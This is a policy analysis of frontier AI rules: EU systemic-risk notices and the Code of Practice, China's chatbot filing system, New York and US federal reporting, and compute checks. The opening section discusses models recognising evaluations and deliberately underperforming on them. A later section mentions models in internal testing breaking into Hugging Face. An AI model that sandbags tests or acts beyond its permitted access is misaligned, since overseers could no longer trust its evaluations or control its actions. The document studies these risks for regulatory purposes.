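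A further difficulty is that models can often tell a test from real use. Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real conversations. Given one random test and one random real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have become much more capable since then, so the figure is probably higher now.

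How much it matters that a model can recognise a test depends on what the company needs to find out. In the ransomware scenario, it needs to know what a determined attacker could get the model to do. Recognising the test makes little difference there unless the model deliberately underperforms, and testers can often recover hidden ability by training the model further on the task. In the scenario where an agent breaks into a system unprompted, the company needs to know what the model tends to do when it treats the consequences as real. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test gives almost no evidence about that.

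The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming, and developers must use the best available techniques to reduce this risk. They must also monitor the model after release, which gives evidence from real use. This is sensible, but it means developers get some of the most important evidence only after customers have the model. That is a good reason to release models gradually, which the Code lists as a possible safeguard but does not require.

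### The case for flexible rules

The immaturity of the science is also the best argument for letting developers choose their own methods. If a 2023 law had fixed a list of cyber tests, today's best models would probably pass or fail nearly all of them, and the results would not help anyone decide which models needed more safeguards. Singer and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early can entrench bad rules while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence for later laws. It follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended "trust but verify".

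The Code's lead drafters made a similar argument. They wanted the EU to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, because how well flexible rules work depends on the officials who judge whether a company has applied them properly. An official assessing a 200-page argument that a model's cyber risk is acceptable needs enough expertise to have written it, which is more than checking the score on a fixed test requires.

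OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, it said the law should go further, Fortune (2026) reported. One expert suggested that tougher rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. OpenAI may be motivated by both safety and competitive advantage, but neither motive shows whether a particular rule is good.

The argument for flexibility is strong for evaluation methods and capability tiers, which may need to change within months, but much weaker for securing the weights. The Code already names specific security measures, such as multi-factor authentication, 256-bit encryption and a register of every copy, and an inspector could check them without resolving any scientific dispute. California and New York could require the same measures now, instead of asking each company to describe its own cybersecurity practices. Immature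 science also doesn't justify leaving the developer as the only judge of its own tests, because a second opinion is more useful when the results are less certain.

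## How China's filing system works

A developer in the EU or California can release a powerful model without official approval. In China, officials test public chatbots before launch. The legal basis for this system is Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures, which does not mention approval. It only requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms.

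Those older rules give a provider ten working days after a service starts to file its name, the algorithm's type and purpose, and a self-assessment. In practice, a company can't launch a chatbot and file two weeks later, although the text alone would allow it. Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, and found that the CAC had set up a second, much more demanding procedure for generative AI alongside the old one. One lawyer said that practice had come first and that formal law-making might follow.

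### Three procedures

A company may now have to deal with up to three procedures, depending on what it offers.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing | Application registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Algorithms that recommend, rank or search, and those that generate synthetic media | Public services running on the provider's own, modified or self-hosted model | Public applications that call a model already filed |
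| Handled by | Central CAC | Provincial office and central CAC | Local office |
| Timing | Within ten working days after launch, under the 2022 rules | Before launch | Before launch |
| Difficulty | Largely a formality | Documents, live tests and often corrections | Lighter, but not automatic |

Specialists disagree about how the algorithm filing and the newer filing for generative services fit together. According to *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a product that combines a generative model, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm needs the newer filing for the generative part and the algorithm filing for the other two. Bit Wise's lawyers described generative services as going through the algorithm filing first, because the rules on deep synthesis also cover them. Public records support the lawyers' account, since leading developers have filed many generative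 functions as algorithms. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for products it sells to businesses. A company planning a chatbot will probably need to make both filings.

The choice between a full filing and a registration depends mainly on who controls the model. A tutoring company, for example, could be in any of these positions:

- Its staff use a chatbot to draft lesson plans. It has nothing to file, because it isn't offering generative AI to the public.
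- Its app sends pupils' questions to a filed model through an API and adds its own prompts and textbook extracts. It normally needs only a registration.
- It trains its own model, or changes another model's weights and runs the result itself. It needs a full filing.
- Its app calls a foreign model that nobody has filed in China. It can't use the registration route, and a full filing would require detailed evidence from the foreign developer.

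Fine-tuning is the hardest case. The lawyers Zhu and Lü (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?"), write that no public rule specifies how much fine-tuning requires a full filing instead of a registration. They suggest considering whether the model's weights changed, whether its abilities changed substantially, whether the company controls it independently, and who is responsible for its output. Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from the compliance firm AppInChina, is stricter and lists any change to the weights as likely to need a full filing.

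Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the EU's one-third compute threshold, but in China the same work could require months of official review. The Chinese approach is more likely to catch a small change that removes a model's safeguards, but it also burdens many companies that have only fine-tuned a model on their product catalogue.

### One company's filing

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model for a public homework chatbot. It starts with its provincial internet office, because requirements vary by province and no public checklist covers the whole country. It usually prepares the algorithm filing at the same time.

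The company then assesses itself. It has to show where its training data came from, using licences, contracts and collection records, and test the model against the national standard, including the 90% mark for safe answers. It submits the results with a description of the model and five attachments:

- a security self-assessment report, which sets out the safety tests and their results
- the service agreement that users will accept
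- the rules that its workers follow when they label data
- the list of keywords that the service blocks
- the questions it used to test the model

The company must also give the provincial office login accounts for a working version of the chatbot. Officials or their outside testers can then ask it anything. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced some of this testing, but Bit Wise could not find out to whom. The CAC doesn't publish what it tests, but all the insiders Bit Wise spoke to agreed that the main concern was content.

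If the chatbot answers most history questions acceptably but gives a forbidden account of a political protest, the company might fine-tune the model again or add a filter, then return it for another test. This can happen several times. Sabio says a common cause of delay is a mismatch between the paperwork and the product, such as a safety report that describes a filter that doesn't work in the test version. Live testing has the advantage of catching faults like this, which officials would miss if they read only the report.

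The central CAC also has a role, but accounts of it conflict. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices only forwarded documents to Beijing. Practice may differ between provinces. According to the CAC's announcements, services complete their filing with the national office and applications register with local ones.

Once the CAC is satisfied, the company receives a filing number. The provincial office announces the filing, and the CAC later adds it to a national list. The company must display the model's name and number prominently in the product or on its details page. The number doesn't replace other permits, so a chatbot that gives medical advice or publishes news may need approval from another regulator. Officials seem to stay in touch with companies after launch, much as they do with social media platforms.

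### How long it takes

Qian estimates in *China's AI Landscape* that the process typically takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for an application that uses an existing one. Sabio gives no fixed figure for a full filing but says it can take several months if the model needs repeated tests.

Beijing's government says it has cut the average filing time from four months to two by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The improvement is plausible, but the figure comes from a city advertising its services to AI companies. If the average covers only completed filings, it also omits companies still in review, where delay matters most.

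Bit Wise suggested that the wait might lead some companies to focus on products for business customers, which face lower hurdles, or to launch abroad while waiting for a result at home. But insiders said that officials interpreted "public" broadly and sometimes included products meant only for businesses.

### When the model changes

A provider must reassess its model after a material update and report changes to the information it filed. The public records contain little sign of either. Qian found that the records generally list families of models rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single "DeepSeek" entry, even though R1, a reasoning model, did much worse than V3 in the Chinese safety tests described earlier.

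The latest official figures also suggest that providers can update a model without a change to their filing being recorded. The CAC recorded 133 new filings in September and October 2026 but only one change to an existing filing, according to its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). More than 1,100 services had filed by then, and their providers almost certainly updated more than one of the models behind them in those two months.

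Some changes do appear in the filing record, though a new generation of model often doesn't. The business news site Yicai, in *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), links to a report of 9 November that Apple had completed a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops.

The CAC may know more than it publishes, since officials keep talking to providers after launch. But if most updates aren't tested again, a company could file a modest model and later release a far more capable one under the same filing number. Officials can notice rude or politically sensitive answers and order a correction. A lack of retesting would matter much more if the filing system were meant to find dangerous abilities before release, because those tend to appear in new versions.

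### What the numbers show

The number of filings has grown quickly. The CAC had accepted 190 by August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the number added that year, and subtracting one from the other gives the 2024 totals. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports the February 2026 figures. Later figures come from Zhu and Lü, Sabio and the CAC.

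| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

There were 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. Registrations grew even faster, from 46 in January and February to 224 in September and October. More companies were adding AI to their products, but the CAC also began a campaign in April against services with missing filings or registrations. Some of the new entries may therefore be older products whose owners had put off filing or registering.

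These totals count approvals, not services still in use. Throughout 2026, each new total equals the previous total plus the new entries, so the CAC doesn't seem to subtract services that have closed. The totals also don't show how many models there are, because one developer can file several services and one filing can cover many versions.

Qian's study covers more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, taken from the lists of generative AI services and the registry of deep synthesis algorithms. Even at the end of that year, the official lists held only 1,183 filed and registered services, so about four-fifths of the records must concern algorithms. The total number of records is therefore a poor measure of how many large models China has.

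Private companies filed most of the models throughout the period. State-owned companies filed fewer. The technology group Inspur filed seven, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Public bodies tended to file narrow tools, such as medical assistants for hospitals and customer service bots for banks. Qian concludes that the sector is more commercial and less centrally directed than talk of a national AI race suggests.

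Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang also accounted for more than 80% of the records. Those places have many engineers and technology companies, but dozens of cities there also offer one-off rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (roughly $70,000 to $700,000) for each filing. A small company might file a barely used model mainly for the money, so a rise in filings is weak evidence of technical progress. Local officials who want impressive totals also have a reason to help companies through the review. That help could make the review less rigorous, though Qian doesn't show that this has happened.

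The study can't cover what never enters the filing system, including military research, tools that companies use internally and services sold only abroad. Its dates run about three months behind actual development, and Qian warns that the data still contain some errors. The conclusions about private ownership and geography seem reliable despite these limits, because the margins are so large. The records are much weaker evidence of which company has the most capable model.

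They also don't show how safe a model is. Yin and colleagues say developers must disclose their risk management, data protection, content moderation and tests of accuracy and security in their filings. The regulator therefore holds much of the information that European and American laws require, but Chinese users see little more than a name and a number.

### Changes in 2026

On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single website for filings on generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services, and closed the separate sites for algorithms and blockchain, according to its notice *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). Companies can submit filings on the new site and the public can look them up. This should reduce some of the confusion that lawyers described in 2024, but the notice announces no change to the tests or to who must take them.

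The system has also spread to new kinds of product. In July, seven services that run on phones completed filings, including ones from Apple, Huawei and Samsung, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Three more phone services followed in September and October, along with the first "humanlike interactive" service the CAC has listed separately. Special rules for such services, which include AI companions, took effect on 15 July. Companion services that reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users, must also undergo a security assessment, according to Yin and colleagues.

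The CAC has not announced the larger reform that one of Bit Wise's lawyers expected. In 2024 the agency was struggling to handle the number of applications and was considering sorting services by risk, so that only the riskier ones would face a full review. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs. More than two years later, the official notices still place a phone assistant and a general chatbot in the same category of filing. In July 2026 China's economic planning agency said it would speed up work on an AI law. That law could give the full filing a clear legal basis, which Article 17 does not provide.

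### Registration or licensing

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy have described the system in almost opposite terms. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by refusing to accept a registration until they were satisfied with the model's safety and security.

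Zhang's description fits the law's wording and the older algorithm filing, and partly fits the registration of applications, which involves local offices and a lighter check. Companies do not formally apply for a licence under Article 17, and the CAC has accepted well over a thousand services.

The evidence on the full filing favours Sheehan's view. Officials use the service before the public can, ask for changes and decide when to issue the number. A company without a number risks having its service taken down. Merits & Tree reports that Huawei has added a check for filings to its app store, so an unfiled app may not reach users. Bit Wise's interviews are more than two years old, but Sabio's guide, updated in August 2026, still describes live tests and repeated corrections. AppInChina sells help with filings, so it gains if the process looks difficult, but the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed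 gave much the same account.

A filing requirement can work as a licensing requirement even if most applicants eventually succeed, so the large number of acceptances doesn't settle whether China's does. The number of companies that apply and then give up would be a better measure, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes only successful filings.

The technology news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024 and found that 137 of them, or about 45%, had completed a filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public. If none of those 60 had filed, the share among the rest would be about 56%. Neither percentage is a pass rate, because some companies hadn't applied and others were waiting for an answer.

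One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. This can leave a company worse off than a formal refusal would. After a refusal, the company would at least know where it stood and might have a decision to challenge. A company that has been through five rounds of tests has no guaranteed date for an answer and no published account of what officials are testing.

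The full filing is therefore, in effect, a licence to offer a generative AI service to the public. It is narrower than a licence to develop AI, since a company can train a model of any size and use it internally without it. Officials already have the early access they would need to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but there is no public evidence that they run such tests.

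## Notification and registers outside China

Chinese officials test a chatbot before the public can use it. The EU and New York require much less of the developer, who sends the authority some information and can then proceed. The US federal government briefly collected similar reports. The value of these declarations depends on what they contain and on whether anyone can tell when one is wrong or missing.

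### The EU's two-week notice

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before the model meets the threshold, because they reserve chips and plan training well in advance. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should therefore estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP must keep monitoring its compute use and notify the Commission if the forecast changes.

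In the notice, which is short, the provider gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it calculated it. For the 405-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, the figure would be 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider needs to include test results only if it wants to contest the classification.

The estimate should cover all compute that contributed to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments doesn't count.

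The estimate may be wrong by up to 30% of the reported figure. A provider that estimated 8 × 10^24 in good faith could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 and sent no notice. The same could happen with any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24. The Commission could close this gap with little extra burden by asking for notices from 7 × 10^24 upwards while leaving the heavier duties at 10^25.

Providers send their notices through EU SEND, a secure platform for exchanging documents with the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they must also use it for safety frameworks, model reports, serious incident reports and requests for reassessment. Companies that have not signed the Code of Practice use it to explain how they intend to comply.

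### Contesting the classification

A provider that thinks its model poses no systemic risk sends its arguments with the notice. It can argue that the model's abilities fall short of those of the most advanced models, using benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. It can also give other reasons why the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission explains that safeguards don't count as an argument, because they reduce a risk that the model still presents. For example, a model may still be able to write malware even if its safeguards make it refuse.

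The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It treats "most advanced" as a standard that changes over time, which should help the provider of an older design. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must show the provider a draft decision and the file and allow a response. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider has the extra duties while it waits.

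Even if a provider succeeds, the Commission can designate the model later, and the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the provider must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

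### The missing public list

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, sixteen months after the rules began to apply, the Commission does not appear to have published the list.

Lack of information is probably not the reason. The AI Office has received information from providers and held compliance talks with them since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Its first formal information requests included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, Mätzler reports, so officials must have at least a working list. Trade secrets don't seem a good reason either, because a bare list of names would reveal little more than that each model had passed 10^25 FLOP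 or that the Commission had designated it.

A public list would let outsiders look for omissions. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab found 39 training summaries and judged that another 20, about a third of the expected total, were missing. Researchers could similarly compare the Commission's list with their own estimates of training compute.

### What New York collects

New York's register will list companies rather than individual models. Under the RAISE Act, large developers will file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services and share the cost of running the scheme, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

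According to the New York State Senate's text, the statement must give every name the company trades under and the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or has done so in the previous five years. Officials can use the statement to see whom to contact and who owns the company, but not to find out how many frontier models it has or how much compute each one took.

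The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for these duties to apply, takes in about $950 a minute. Large companies will probably file anyway, because the form is easy and an open breach would be embarrassing.

### The American federal experiment

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required much more revealing reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition,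 the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

As Ansari describes, the order also required companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second with an internal network faster than 100 gigabits a second. A cluster at that speed would need about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Article 52 has no equivalent requirement. Hardware reports are useful because officials can compare them with the model reports. If a company declared a huge cluster but no large training run, officials could ask what the cluster was for.

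The Commerce Department began collecting information under the order in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required companies to report each quarter any training runs or clusters they planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds, then answer detailed questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

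The department never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 and three days later ordered a review of what agencies had done under it. Ansari argues that the order still showed governments could administer compute-based reporting. That seems fair for a small number of cooperative companies, but the order ended too soon to show whether their reports were accurate.

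| | EU notice | New York statement | US rule proposed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A model | A company | A company's training runs and clusters |
| Timing | Within two weeks of meeting or foreseeing the threshold | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |
| Main contents | Compute and how the provider estimated it | Names, offices and owners | Training plans, security and test results |
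| Status | In force | Required from 1 January 2027 | Abandoned |

### Proposals for a fuller register

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly called for a national register in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). They argued mainly that governments could not sensibly regulate large models without knowing which ones existed and what they could do.

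Hadfield later designed a register with McKernon, Glasser and Cheng in *AI Model Registries* (2024). It would record a model's architecture, size, training compute, data and safety evaluation results. To encourage registration, the law would require other businesses to use only registered models, with fines as a secondary means of enforcement. This is a clever way to reach developers that sell their models, because their customers would have their own reasons to check that the models are registered. It would be much less effective for models that companies use only internally, and it would not affect criminals.

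Not all of this information needs to be public, or even held by the government. A public register could sensibly list the model's name, versions, developer, release date and a contact for urgent faults. The regulator would also hold the compute figure and a summary of test results in confidence. The developer would keep detailed records of its data and methods and produce them on request, as it already does with the EU's technical documentation.

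A register also needs two kinds of update. Developers should report important changes, such as a new version or owner, as they happen, and confirm the whole entry on fixed dates, as the Commerce Department's quarterly reports would have required. If developers report only changes, officials can't tell whether an unchanged entry is still correct or the developer has forgotten to update it.

### What a register can do

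Notices give a regulator early warning. If an EU provider notifies the AI Office of a model before training starts, the office has months to find evaluators and discuss the tests. This early warning is probably the most valuable feature of Article 52, and it places almost no burden on the provider.

Notices could also improve later rules. The Commission is still reviewing the 10^25 threshold, and it could use the notices to count the models that a 10^26 threshold would exempt and identify the companies that made them. It would not have to rely on outside estimates, as researchers do. New York's statements would be of little use here because they don't describe the models.

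A register is less helpful after an incident. Suppose AI customer service agents at four banks begin sending refunds to the same fraudster. Investigators would want to know whether the agents ran on one model, who could fix it and which other companies used it. Once the banks had established which version they were using, a good register would identify the developer. But finding the other companies using it would require the developer's customer records, and nobody has a complete list of the people who downloaded an open-weight model.

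Critics may reasonably worry that a register will become a licence, as China's filing procedure did. Whether this happens depends more on the regulator's legal powers than on the registration form. The Commission cannot delay a release by refusing a notice, because Article 52 does not make release conditional on acceptance. A law that let customers use only registered models would be riskier, because an official could delay sales by delaying an entry. Such a law would need to make registration take effect as soon as the developer submits a complete form.

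### Missing and outdated entries

Some powerful models may legally be left off the EU's register. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In a 2026 commentary for Internet Law Review, Zhang Ying argues that it is therefore open to dispute whether the Act covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, because they were still in internal testing. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run and expects early notice, but its guidelines refer to models that a provider intends to market. A developer that trained a model purely for its own research could argue that it did not have to notify the Commission.

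Other providers may keep quiet. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an EU official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the compulsory training summary. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has since opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream developers. Whistleblowers seem most likely to reveal an undeclared internal model, since customers would never see it.

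An entry can also comply with the rules and still be out of date. The Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same main training run as one model, even if the provider sells it under a new name. It chose this approach because nobody has found a good way to distinguish a minor update from a new model. But after another year of training in coding and tool use, a version may be far better at hacking than the one in the original notice. The rule can also postpone a provider's duties, since a December 2026 release that descends from a model marketed before August 2025 may not have to comply until August 2027.

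The safety framework and model report should show the AI Office some of these changes. A public list of models would show them only if it also listed versions.

### Checking the declared compute

Officials can compare the two estimates of training compute that the EU's guidelines suggest. One is based on the model's architecture and training data, and the other on the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16,000 H100s would need about 69 days to train the 405-billion-parameter model. If the provider's records showed 120 days, it would have to explain the other 51 or so.

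Electricity use is another check on declared training compute. Training at 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100 hours. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is close to 10 gigawatt-hours. A provider that declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP but used 20 gigawatt-hours on the same chips would need to explain the difference. But a data centre may run many jobs, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training.

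Cloud companies could warn a regulator when a customer's computing use approached a threshold. A warning at half of 10^25 FLOP would come after about 3.5 million H100 hours. Customers could avoid triggering the warning by splitting their work among several cloud companies, so those companies would need to share records.

Counting operations on the chip would be more direct. The H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's software may be able to interfere with them. One alternative would put as many as 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, using about half a percent of its transistors. Another would place a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything entering and leaving the chip. The separate processor would be easier to protect, but nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down.

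Yonadav Shavit proposed a different method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training, and the developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that their snapshots matched a declared run. If a hidden run had used 10% of a company's chips, inspectors who checked 30 would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one chip from that run. If it had used 1%, they would need to check about 300 for a similar chance. This works only if inspectors know about all the chips, which is another reason to register large clusters.

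### Protecting developers' secrets

Regulators need more sensitive information to carry out better checks. A thief would gain little from the EU's two-figure compute estimate or New York's list of offices. The reports under Executive Order 14110 were a more attractive target because they described how companies protected their model weights. The AI Office now holds comparable material in the safety frameworks and model reports it receives, which cover security and dangerous abilities.

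Encryption in transit no longer protects a document once someone opens it. The Commission has a legal duty to keep what it receives confidential, but that won't protect the documents if a foreign intelligence service breaks into its computers. Regulators should therefore avoid collecting material that they need only to inspect. Training logs and weight snapshots can stay on the developer's premises, where inspectors can examine them without taking copies. This makes inspections slower, but leaking the security plans of every leading developer would do more harm than leaving a few entries out of the register.

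## Approval before release and powers to block a model

A regulator can know all about a model and still have no power to stop its release. Legislatures have four main ways to create that power:

- Under a licence, the developer has to make the case to an authority before release, and official silence keeps the model off the market.
- Compulsory testing makes the developer hand the model to testers before release. Unless the law also sets a pass mark, the developer can still release a model that does badly.
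- A ban on unreasonable risk leaves the decision to the developer, who needs no permission but may have to defend its judgement in court.
- A stop order lets an authority or a court halt a model that the developer could otherwise release. The authority has to make the case, and its silence lets the model out.

The choice between licences and stop orders matters most when the evidence about a model is unclear, as it usually is. In such cases, a licence requirement keeps the model off the market, while a stop-order system leaves it available. China's filing system works much like a licence for services offered to the public, while recent American proposals mostly rely on stop orders.

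### Early attempts

California's SB 1047 was the best-known attempt to ban unreasonable risk. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them.

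The bill did not require an official to approve a model before release. The developer made that judgement itself, and the attorney general could go to court if the developer broke the law. Axios reported in 2024 that Anthropic did not support the bill but had suggested changes. Anthropic mainly wanted the state to hold companies responsible for harm they had caused and to do less enforcement before harm occurred. Legislators accepted some of these changes.

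Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting to its coverage. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. The ban itself was also vague, much as Governor Hochul later said of New York's version. Negligence law routinely requires companies to judge what is reasonable, but courts applying it can draw on decades of earlier cases.

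India briefly tried something closer to a licence. On 1 March 2024 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users an AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. The advisory followed an answer by Google's Gemini about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that a minister considered unlawful. It set out no procedure for getting permission and no standard for granting it, and it could apply to any language model, since all are unreliable to some degree. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with an advisory that dropped the permission requirement but still asked for warning labels. India's experience is weak evidence about licensing in general because the government never ran a working system.

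In 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

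### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government blocked two AI models without a law written for that purpose. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had released Fable widely that week, took both models offline to comply.

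Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) reports that the government did not publish the order, which Anthropic said cited national security powers. Eighteen days later, the Commerce Department withdrew the order. In a second letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the department told Anthropic that the company no longer needed a licence.

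Anthropic disagreed with how officials had handled the matter, but not with the idea of a power to block models. In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company said it wanted "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The episode weakens the objection that a new law would give the federal government a power it lacks. Officials already have such a power in practice, with no published standard or fixed time limit. It is also poorly suited to protecting safety, because export controls deal with foreign access and would probably not stop a company from offering a dangerous model to verified Americans or running it in its own laboratory.

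### The federal proposals of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that the announcement of Mythos's cyber abilities motivated Trahan. According to a *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, a federal centre would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to examine the largest developers. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the audits would come after training and no agency could veto a release, so this was not pre-market review.

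The two representatives turned the safety part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and added a power to stop models. The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that it would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block some unsafe models. An undated item from Newsquawk, a market news service, cites a Punchbowl report that the senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

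Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The company promised within days to rewrite part of it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Frontier developers, with the main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for the biggest spenders | The most advanced models | Frontier AI companies |
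| Test for blocking | No separate test | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | The model is unsafe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | A court, if an attorney general sues over a breach | The Secretary of Commerce | The government, though a company could go to court | A federal court |
| Burden of proof | The attorney general | The Secretary at a hearing, then the company in court | Unsettled | The Commerce Department |
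| State laws | Overrides laws on developing models for three years | Overrides laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws | Covers the same subjects as the FRONTIER Act, and also stops states suspending models |
| Status | The FRONTIER Act replaced its safety part | Introduced in the House, not law | No published text in September, then reportedly on hold | Never introduced, under revision |

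None of the four would require a developer to get a licence for a model. The FRONTIER Act would instead license the verification organisations that check developers. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the industry and that its methods were adequate. It could lose the licence if models it had verified lacked adequate safeguards.

### How a stop order would work

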